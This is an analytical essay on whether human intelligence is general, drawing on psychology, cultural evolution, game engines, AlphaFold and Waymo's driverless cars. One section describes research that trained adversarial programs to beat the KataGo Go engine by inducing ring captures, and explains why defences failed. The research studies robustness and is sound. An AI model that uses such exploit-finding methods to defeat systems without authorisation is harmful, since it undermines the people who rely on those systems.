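Human breadth can be remarkable even though perfect generality is impossible. There will always be tasks at which something very simple beats something very intelligent. A scrap of paper with a safe's combination on it will open the safe faster than any genius, but a person is still more general than the scrap of paper.

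Chollet takes a similar view and calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues think this is a contradiction in terms, but something can be general within limits. A general hospital treats only people, and we call it general because it treats a wide range of their conditions, unlike an eye clinic.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer the complaint that the dispute is only semantic by arguing that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think people are general will aim too low and merely copy people. This is a good reason to choose another word, but it is not evidence about whether human intelligence is general. They propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is a system that can learn to beat people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. If the range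 of tasks people can do were really narrow, it would be strange to build it into such an ambitious goal.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "general" has no meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each comes up and what resources are available. That seems correct, and it explains how LeCun and Hassabis could disagree about whether human intelligence is general. Majumdar also argues that people don't satisfy any formal notion of generality, because their competence depends on the tasks they are used to. But by his own account, any system's generality is relative to a set of tasks, so people may well be general relative to some large sets and not to others.

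### What evidence could settle

LeCun and Hassabis agree about most of the facts. Neither thinks that a finite brain can do everything or that people play chess as well as computers, and LeCun's paper says that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". They disagree about whether to call that ability "general", which is a question about words that no experiment will answer.

LeCun also made a falsifiable prediction in his interview with Fridman. He imagined cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a fixed random order. All the information from the eye would still reach the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in a scene would arrive far apart, at neurons not directly connected to each other. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Scrambling the fibres would not harm a learner that made no assumptions about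 space, so the size of the child's loss would measure how specialised the brain's wiring is.

Nobody could do this to a child, but Goldblum and colleagues tested networks that faced a similar problem, since the networks' design also assumes that neighbouring inputs are related. The networks still learned something. Although networks are not brains, the result suggests that specialised wiring can make unfamiliar tasks harder without making them impossible.

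Researchers could use games as a gentler test of people. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the matter, because its designers kept only games that people could solve. A better test would add games that break people's basic expectations, for example by making objects disappear at random or shuffling the cells of the grid in a fixed way, so that a solid square looks like scattered dots. If people could hardly learn such games and machines learned them easily, LeCun would have his example of a task with a pattern that people can't see. If people were slower but eventually learned them, that would be evidence for the broad learning ability Hassabis describes, at least when the task gives them enough time.

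## Where the breadth of human ability comes from

One person can learn to drive, speak Welsh, bake bread and do long division, and no other animal can learn nearly as wide a range of skills. This might be because people have an all-purpose ability to reason, or because they already know a lot that applies to almost any new task. Skills learned in one subject might carry over to others, or people might be unusually good at learning from each other.

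### What people already know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how people cope when a game breaks their expectations. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Then they made versions that worked the same way but looked different. For each version they recruited 120 new players, who knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish quickly.

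| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No visual clues to what anything is | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did.

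In the version without visual clues, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. Those who finished had learned a game that looked like nothing they knew, which is some evidence of a general ability to learn. But they took about eleven times as long as players of the original, and they could still rely on normal gravity and arrow keys. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

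Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a learning program on a smaller game that the program could manage. People needed about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when the researchers disguised the objects. The program, which started out knowing nothing about the world, needed about 4 million either way, some 600 times as many as people needed with the disguise. The experiment can't show whether people learned better or used knowledge that the disguise left intact, such as that games have goals and that things fall down. The program is also old, and GPT-6 Astra, which like people starts with a great deal of knowledge, now uses fewer actions than they do in ARC Prize's games.

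Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Special-purpose modules and general reasoning

Some of this knowledge appears very early. Babies expect an object to hold together as it moves by two months, but they can't distinguish a cliff from a step they can walk down until about 18 months. Dubey and colleagues noticed that removing kinds of knowledge that appear earlier in infancy tended to slow their players more.

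Many evolutionary psychologists think the mind consists largely of modules, mechanisms that each evolved to deal with one kind of problem, such as recognising faces or detecting cheats. A module is fast and reliable on the problem it evolved for, whereas a general reasoner has to work out which of countless facts matter and which actions to try, perhaps while a predator is approaching. But modules can be inflexible. For example, if something interrupts a digger wasp while it is measuring a hole for its larva, the wasp has to start the whole routine again.

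In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), Leda Cosmides and John Tooby distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which solves new ones. They think people have many dedicated mechanisms but can also improvise, mainly by reasoning about causes and effects.

A well-known puzzle provides evidence for both. Each card in a set has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides include an A, a 3 and a 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has a 3 on its back. Most choose the A alone, or the A and the 3. The right answer is the A and the 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. Only 10 to 20 per cent of people get this right, but more than 75 per cent solve a version set in a familiar situation. For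 example, to check that everyone who surfs in cold water wears a wetsuit, you look at the cold-water surfers and at the people without wetsuits.

Cosmides and Tooby attribute the difference to modules for social exchange and for avoiding danger. The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman and his colleagues gave people 70 such problems, some about danger or exchange and some with arbitrary rules. In Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, Kaufman reports that people found the problems about danger or exchange easier, as the module theory predicts. But people with higher general ability were more accurate on every kind, including those the modules supposedly evolved to solve. So even if the modules exist, they probably don't fully explain how people solve these problems.

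### General ability in other animals

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed the evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence* and concluded that some other animals probably have general reasoning. If so, general reasoning alone may not explain why human ability is so broad. When researchers give mice a set of different learning tasks, a single factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in their performance, a little less than in people. Mice that score high on this factor also search a complicated maze more efficiently and are better at working out what a new item means by ruling out the alternatives. Differences in fear or physical ability don't seem to explain the result. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) have since found similar evidence in pigeons, reported in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

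The results for our closest relatives are less consistent. One study found a general factor in 99 chimpanzees, but another, using similar tests, found none in 106 chimpanzees or in human two-year-olds. *A Modular Mind?* (2012) found none in 99 animals from seven primate species. Burkart and colleagues blame small samples for many of the negative results. This is reasonable, since psychologists needed data on thousands of people to agree about human test scores.

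Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that a general factor is a statistical pattern in a population and doesn't show how any animal's mind works. This is a good objection to relying on correlations alone. The maze and ruling-out tests partly answer it for mice, because they check whether the factor predicts something that looks like reasoning. But even if mice do have a general ability, they can't learn long division, so some general ability isn't enough for human breadth. People must have much more of it, or something else as well.

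Psychologists often identify a module by its speed and ease, but Burkart and colleagues also point out that a skill learned slowly can become just as quick with practice. They call inborn mechanisms primary modules and these practised skills secondary modules. Chimpanzees from groups that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other groups don't. Likewise, someone who solves equations at a glance didn't inherit a module for algebra. Speed and ease are therefore weaker evidence for human specialisation, because a mind full of specialised skills may have acquired many of them with a general ability to learn.

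### Why expertise stays narrow

Chess masters have a secondary module of this kind. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. In Chase and Simon's *Perception in Chess* (1973), a master, a strong amateur and a beginner looked at a position from the middle of a real game for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it from memory. Of about 25 pieces, the master placed 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

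Chase and Simon concluded that chess masters don't have better memories in general. People can hold only about five items in mind at once, but for a master one item can be a familiar group of four or five pieces, which they called a chunk.

Three players are too few to show that the advantage disappears completely, and later work found that it doesn't. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined studies of chess, music, programming and other fields. In 49 of 55 experiments, experts remembered even scrambled material better than novices did, though the advantage was modest. This fits the idea of chunks, because a few familiar groups turn up by chance even in random arrangements.

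A chess master knows tens of thousands of chunks that are useless outside chess. We should therefore expect little far transfer, which is improvement at a task only loosely related to the one practised, such as mathematics after chess lessons. Near transfer, between closely related tasks, is much more common. For example, someone who can drive one car can drive most others.

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of general ability. But people who score high may be more likely to take up chess and stick with it, so we need experiments to find out whether chess makes people cleverer. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined experiments that taught children chess or music, or trained their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Music lessons seemed to improve children's other abilities and schoolwork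 by 0.25 standard deviations when the comparison group did nothing special, but by only 0.03 when that group also had a new activity to be excited about. For memory training, the benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Children who had memory training did improve at other memory tasks, by about 0.44, even against an active comparison group.

Chess had the largest apparent benefit, 0.34, but the benefit was 0.10 in the only chess study that gave the comparison group another activity. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, later combined results from nearly 22,000 people of all ages. When they looked at studies with active comparison groups and corrected for unpublished failures, they found that the average far transfer was zero for every kind of training they examined. The evidence on chess was still thin, because only three samples had active comparison groups. Burkart and colleagues mention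 studies in which memory training did raise general ability, in mice and sometimes in people, but Gobet and Sala's much larger collection is better evidence about people.

These findings don't contradict a broad capacity to learn, because a person can learn many different things even if learning one doesn't make her better at another. A woman who spends a year on the violin and the next on Korean may end up able to do both, even if the violin did nothing for her Korean. A chess engine that has learned chess can't go on to learn Korean.

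In the early twentieth century, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that learning transfers to the extent that two tasks share elements. This theory, which Sala and Gobet favour, explains why prior knowledge helped so much in Dubey and colleagues' game and why chess lessons helped so little with other tasks. Nearly every task involves objects, so knowing how they behave is widely useful. Reading also helps with a great many tasks, but knowledge of chess applies to very few. The training studies can't measure how much people gain from language or from a toddler's knowledge of objects, because the children in both groups already had these.

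### Learning from other people

People also differ from other animals in how much they learn from each other. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose this age because the children hadn't yet started school. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better at everything. The table gives the percentage of correct responses, including results for some individual tasks.

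| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Using a noise to find a hidden reward | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at dealing with objects, but far better at dealing with people. Much of their lead in the social tasks comes from one task, copying a solution, without which it would fall from 38 points to about 20. The apes also had to copy a human, which might have put them at a disadvantage, although Herrmann and colleagues say that earlier studies with these tasks found no significant effect from this.

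The children also did better at physical tasks that required them to work out a hidden cause without using a tool. The researchers therefore acknowledge another possible explanation, that people may be especially good at understanding hidden causes, such as other people's intentions.

Human adults are much better than chimpanzees at physical problems too. Herrmann and colleagues think children's social skills come first and let them learn other skills from the people around them. The results fit this account but don't prove it, because a stronger general ability could also develop after age two and a half.

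Burkart and colleagues think learning from others may have first made general intelligence worth having. A young animal that has to work everything out for itself wastes effort and can learn the wrong things. If it copies its mother instead, it learns from an animal that has survived to adulthood.

In people, this kind of learning builds up over generations. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. The Inuit of the central Arctic had no wood suitable for long bows, so they made short ones from driftwood, horn and antler. These materials withstand squeezing better than stretching, so the Inuit lashed a web of sinew to the side that stretches when the bow is drawn. They also needed to know how to make parkas, snow houses and lamps, and find seals' breathing holes.

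In the 1840s, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's well-equipped British expedition near King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries. The men had about two years to learn how to live there, and all of them died. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he asked the Netsilik to teach him, and his whole crew survived. The comparison is imperfect because lead from tinned food may have weakened Franklin's men.

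The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because they were living in a place they already knew well. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members. The survivors remembered kayaks, fish spears and bows but couldn't make them, and for about 40 years they went short of food without them. They started using these tools again as soon as visitors from Baffin Island showed them how to make them, and their population grew.

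Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role. In the National Academies' *In the Light of Evolution* (2010), he argues that people evolved to survive by working out causes and cooperating, and that they use metaphor to apply the same abilities to abstract subjects. The two views are compatible, since somebody had to think of putting sinew on a bow and others had to see that it was an improvement. But the Arctic cases suggest that each person adds very little to what people already know, and that most of what anyone can do comes from others. This also makes the breadth of language models less surprising, since developers train them on a large part of what people have written down.

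### Which people to compare with machines

"Human ability" can mean what one person can do, what the best expert in each field can do, or what the whole species can do with its tools and books. Whether a machine outperforms humans can depend on which meaning is used.

Suppose ten people with different trades each score 90 out of 100 at their own trade and 20 at the other nine, while a machine scores 60 at all ten. Each person averages 27 to the machine's 60, so the machine has more breadth than any of them, and it beats each of them at nine of the ten trades. But each trade has a person who beats the machine, so an employer who wanted the best work would never choose the machine.

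If we compare machines with the whole human species and count people's tools as part of human ability, then chess engines are included, and humanity plays chess as well as the best engine. No machine could ever surpass people by this standard, because anything it could do would count as a human ability. The comparison makes sense only if we exclude the machines we are comparing people with.

Arguments for human generality often compare one machine with the whole species. People have written symphonies, eradicated smallpox and landed on the moon, but hardly anyone has done even one of these things. The opposite mistake is to compare one mathematician with the thousands of AI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. We should compare one system with one person to find out whether a machine is as general as a person. Whether people still have an advantage depends on how the best people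 at each job compare with all the available machines.

Even one person's abilities are hard to separate from those of the species. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. If we take away an adult's books and phone to make the comparison fair, they still have language, arithmetic and everything else other people taught them.

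## What superhuman performance in one domain shows

Garry Kasparov learned much of his chess from other people, and Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997, also relied on human chess knowledge. Grandmasters helped its programmers write a formula that scored each position on features such as the pieces on the board, the king's safety and the placement of pawns.

The program then looked ahead. Suppose it has to choose between two moves. The opponent can answer the first move in two ways, which lead to positions worth 0 and +1 to the program. The two answers to the second move lead to −5 and +3. A good opponent picks whichever answer is worse for the program, so the first move is worth 0 and the second −5, and the program plays the first. Once it has found the answer worth −5, it can skip the other answer, because the second move is already worse than the first. Deep Blue searched long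 sequences of moves this way, examining more than 100 million positions a second.

### From Go to proteins

Deep Blue's method did badly at Go, a game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. This was partly because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, while chess has about 10⁴⁷. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, nobody could find good rules for judging a Go position either, so programs had to learn to judge positions themselves. AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then by playing itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

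AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it worked:

1. The developers gave the program the rules, and it began by playing itself at random.
2. For each position, a neural network estimated how promising every move was and how the game would probably end.
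3. A search used those estimates to look ahead and choose a move.
4. After each game, the program adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the search's choices and the actual result. This made the next search better.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess engine, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

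The four hours of learning took place with 5,000 specialised chips producing the practice games. The full training used about 2.9 billion positions, which a person studying one position a second without sleeping would need about 90 years to cover.

The method also worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that beat Stockfish at chess couldn't play shogi. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong, but that is true only of the method. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, count AlphaZero as a narrow superintelligence, though less narrow than Deep Blue.

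AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take years. AlphaFold compares the order of amino acids in a protein with the order in related proteins. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as proteins evolve, which gives a clue to which parts of the chain lie side by side. AlphaFold learned to use such clues from a public archive of structures that biologists had already worked out for around 100,000 different proteins.

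In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures biologists have just solved but not published, and competitors typically have three weeks to predict the structures. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that these proteins are harder to predict than most. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program's median error was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 ångströms. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

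AlphaFold is superhuman in a slightly different sense from a chess engine, because no biologist could ever tell from a sequence how the protein would fold. The alternatives to AlphaFold were other programs and slow laboratory work.

### What the three tasks had in common

| System | What stays fixed | How to score an attempt | Where the skill came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | The rules of chess | Win, draw or loss | Grandmasters' knowledge and fast search |
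| AlphaZero | The rules of each game | Win, draw or loss | As many practice games as the computers could play |
| AlphaFold | The physics of folding | Distance from the measured structure | About 100,000 solved structures |

A new teacher with a difficult class has none of these advantages. She can't replay Tuesday's lesson ten thousand times to see what would happen if she ignored the boy at the back. Her colleagues disagree about what a good lesson is, and next year's class will be different. People still learn to teach from a few hundred lessons and some advice. AlphaZero's victories are good evidence that machines can master other board games, but very weak evidence that they can learn to teach.

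AlphaFold was a new network with a design based on what biologists and physicists know about proteins, and its skill did not come from AlphaZero's skill at Go. People at DeepMind, including David Silver and Demis Hassabis, who worked on both systems, carried their experience from one problem to the other.

Developers can sometimes add the features a task lacks, though. Protein folding became suitable for machine learning only because biologists had spent decades archiving protein structures. A firm does something similar for telephone support when it records every call and notes which customers were satisfied.

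### Moravec's rising water

Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox as evidence that people are specialised. It is named after the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that machines could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement but very little time to improve abstract reasoning, so a machine can match people more easily at chess than at walking across a cluttered room.

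Ten years later Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that was slowly flooding as computers improved. Arithmetic and memorising were the lowlands, which had flooded first. Chess and proving theorems were the foothills, which the water had just reached. Movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people were the high peaks. He expected the water to cover these too within another fifty years.

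AI can take decades to go from beginner to superhuman level in a single domain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968, and suggests that programs passed human beginners by about 1987 and reached superhuman level in 2017, about 30 years later. A machine that has just reached a beginner's standard at some job may therefore not be about to take it over.

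Moravec's picture describes well how people can lose ground to many separate machines, none of which has any breadth. It is less useful for predicting which ability machines will master next. The evolutionary explanation suggests that older abilities should hold out longest, but chess and conversation are both recent by evolutionary standards, and machines learned conversation decades after chess. The supply of practice material explains that order better, since a chess program can produce its own games, while conversation required an enormous stock of text and computers that could learn from it. Researchers were also bad at predicting how hard each ability would be for machines. They used to list recognising objects in images among the problems that only a machine with general intelligence could solve, but quite narrow programs now do it. Protein folding doesn't appear in Moravec's picture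 because it was never a human skill.

### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

A superhuman Go program can be beaten, although, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), Lee Sedol came to think of Go programs as an "entity that cannot be defeated". In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) defeated KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, by training an attacker, a program whose only purpose was to beat it. The attacker played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position.

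Their first attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, which ended the game. It won 99.9 per cent of the time, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired program. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

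The second attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than any person. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million steps before each move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. So a novice can beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats the world's best professionals, as in rock, paper, scissors.

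People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Playing online without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving it a head start of nine stones, which would let a professional beat practically anyone.

Many of the same researchers tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) and trained new attackers against each. The table shows how often the attackers won and how much the Go program searched before each move.

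| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of new attacks and retraining, first attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of new attacks and retraining, second attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

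The 91 per cent came from a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The other attackers all used some form of ring.

The defences partly worked. An earlier version of KataGo trained on ring positions won all 50 of its test games against the original attacker, and the attacker that won 81 per cent of its games won only 4 per cent when the program searched eight times as much. But none of the defences withstood every new attacker, and training a new attacker often took a small fraction of the computing used to train the Go program.

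The pattern of failures is more informative than the win rates. A beginner who hears about the trick once can watch for rings of any shape, but KataGo learned to defend the kinds of ring it had practised on and then lost to a longer one. The researchers suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may never try such a strategy. So a system can beat every champion and still have narrow skill even within Go, handling one part of the game worse than a beginner.

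### Whether KataGo is still superhuman

Adam Gleave, who led the research, told Scientific American that his team had started to say "typically superhuman" (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*). David Wu, who first developed KataGo, calls strong Go programs superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. Both are more careful than *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which states the more obvious conclusion in its title.

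Wu's description seems right, and which half of it matters depends on who is playing. A professional who uses KataGo to check her games can trust nearly all of its advice, because large rings hardly ever come up. Someone who bets on KataGo against all challengers will eventually face one who knows the trick. Such a weakness barely changes an average over ordinary opponents, like the average in Legg and Hutter's measure, but it determines the score under the maximin rule, which counts only the worst result.

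The comparison with people is a little unfair to KataGo, because no human champion has faced an opponent who could practise for months against a frozen copy of his brain. Such an opponent might well find a trick that beat him, but the champion would probably notice after a few losses and change how he played. KataGo doesn't learn between games, so it keeps losing in the same way until somebody retrains it.

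### Driverless cars

A driverless car will meet strange situations even if nobody is trying to trick it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs about 4,000 such cars in American cities. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's own count, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles up to June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the difference as 841 crashes, which means Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

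Waymo had to estimate the human figure from police reports, with a 32 per cent correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the reduction would still be more than 70 per cent.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American car insurers' research body, supports Waymo's safety claims. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, it found that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The advantage varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher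 than the human one.

IIHS president David Harkey concludes in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and points out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. The human average includes those drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, careful driver in a new car.

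On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of freeway near San Francisco that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes officials who called the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it suspended freeway rides in all its cities.

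Waymo had already tried to fix the problem in June by recalling nearly 3,900 cars, after cars failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter (2026) reports more than a dozen such incidents.

Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with the freeway ban because the company compares its cars with human drivers only on ordinary streets. Freeways have fewer junctions and no pedestrians, but they also have high speeds and unusual closures. When Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

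Like KataGo, the cars perform very well on average but repeated a mistake after a fix. Unlike Go, driving has no complete set of rules for a developer to write down, and people rely on a lot of general knowledge when something odd happens. A driver who sees cones and men in orange jackets knows that somebody is working there and might step out. The crash rate matters much more to a pedestrian in Phoenix than whether the car knows any of this, but a road worker on a California freeway can't rely much on a crash rate from city streets.

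### Whether chess ever needed intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that could only play chess would beat everyone at it. He thought that a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

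Many people have reacted the same way to machines that recognise speech or faces. In his book, Hofstadter credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

One explanation is that people change the standard for intelligence to protect their idea of themselves. In 2023 the psychologists Santoro and Monin published five studies, with 5,111 participants, of how news about AI affects ideas of human nature. They first sorted 20 human attributes into those that people thought AI shared, such as using logic and language, and those that seemed distinctively human. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people in the main experiment read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each human attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings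 to distinctively human attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships.

The result fits the goalposts explanation but doesn't establish it, because the participants rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Some may also have taken "essential" to mean "what sets people apart", and learning that machines can use logic is a good reason to change that answer.

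AI can also have the opposite effect. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines seem to have social and emotional abilities, people see other humans as less human and treat them worse. According to pilyoung's *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, exposure to ChatGPT made participants doubt that the human mind is unique in what it can do or feel.

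The other explanation is that people learned something about chess. Hofstadter had believed that only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. Then he saw a program come close, even though it could do nothing else and so plainly had no general intelligence. He was right to give up that belief, and refusing to would have been much more like moving the goalposts. Similarly, a doctor who thinks that only one disease causes a certain rash should change her mind when she finds the rash in a patient without that disease.

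This defence works only if there is an independent reason to think the machine lacks general intelligence. There was one in Deep Blue's case, because it could not play draughts. If people decide that a task never needed intelligence only because a machine has now done it, no achievement could ever count in a machine's favour. The defence is also much harder to use against a general-purpose model, which can switch from chess to poetry on request.

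Even when the defence succeeds, it adds one more task to those that a narrow machine can take over. Hofstadter thought carefully and knew a lot about minds and computers, but he still wrongly judged that chess needed general intelligence. Others may be making the same mistake today about jobs that seem to need a person's full range of abilities.

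## Whether many specialised abilities add up to general intelligence

If a company bought narrow systems, such as a chess engine, AlphaFold and driverless cars, until it had one for every job, the collection could do all the jobs people did at that time. How well it could handle a job nobody had planned for would depend on how its abilities were combined. The company could keep a separate specialist for each task, have specialists divide the work between them, or train a single model on all the tasks at once.

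### A specialist for every task

People can choose among separate programs as they choose among apps on a phone. This works well for common tasks that stay the same. A bank can have one program that reads cheques, another that flags fraud and another that forecasts how much cash each branch will need.

A collection of specialised programs works badly for jobs that mix skills. If a job can call for any three of 20 skills, there are 1,140 possible combinations, and 20 programs with one skill each can't do any of them unless a person passes the work from one program to the next. New tasks are a bigger problem, because a program that reads cheques is little help to anyone building one that answers complaints. The collection resembles Block's table of conversations, except that it holds programs instead of replies. Its owners can make it cover any list of tasks they can write down and pay for,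 but it can't do tasks that aren't on the list.

### Services and agents that share the work

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a collection without this limit in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop into "comprehensive AI services", a large set of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. When somebody asks for something that no existing system can do, one of these services trains a new system, tests it and adds it to the set. The set can eventually cover anything AI can learn, although none of the systems that do the work has to be general.

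Drexler wanted to show that people could have the benefits of general AI without building one powerful agent that pursues its own goals. That may be right, but his scheme still requires general intelligence in Chollet's sense. A service that could quickly produce a good system for any task would be an extremely general learner, and the collection would be only as adaptable as that service.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general ability may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it, which they call a patchwork AGI. If a firm wants a report on a competitor, for example, one agent might split up the job, another find the accounts, another extract the figures and another write code to analyse them. Cost is a large part of their reasoning, since running the best available model is wasteful when a small, cheap one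 can do the work.

The saving from using specialists may matter less as computing costs fall. Genewein and colleagues, who list large groups of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Once a job costs only pennies, few people will assemble a team of specialists to reduce the cost further.

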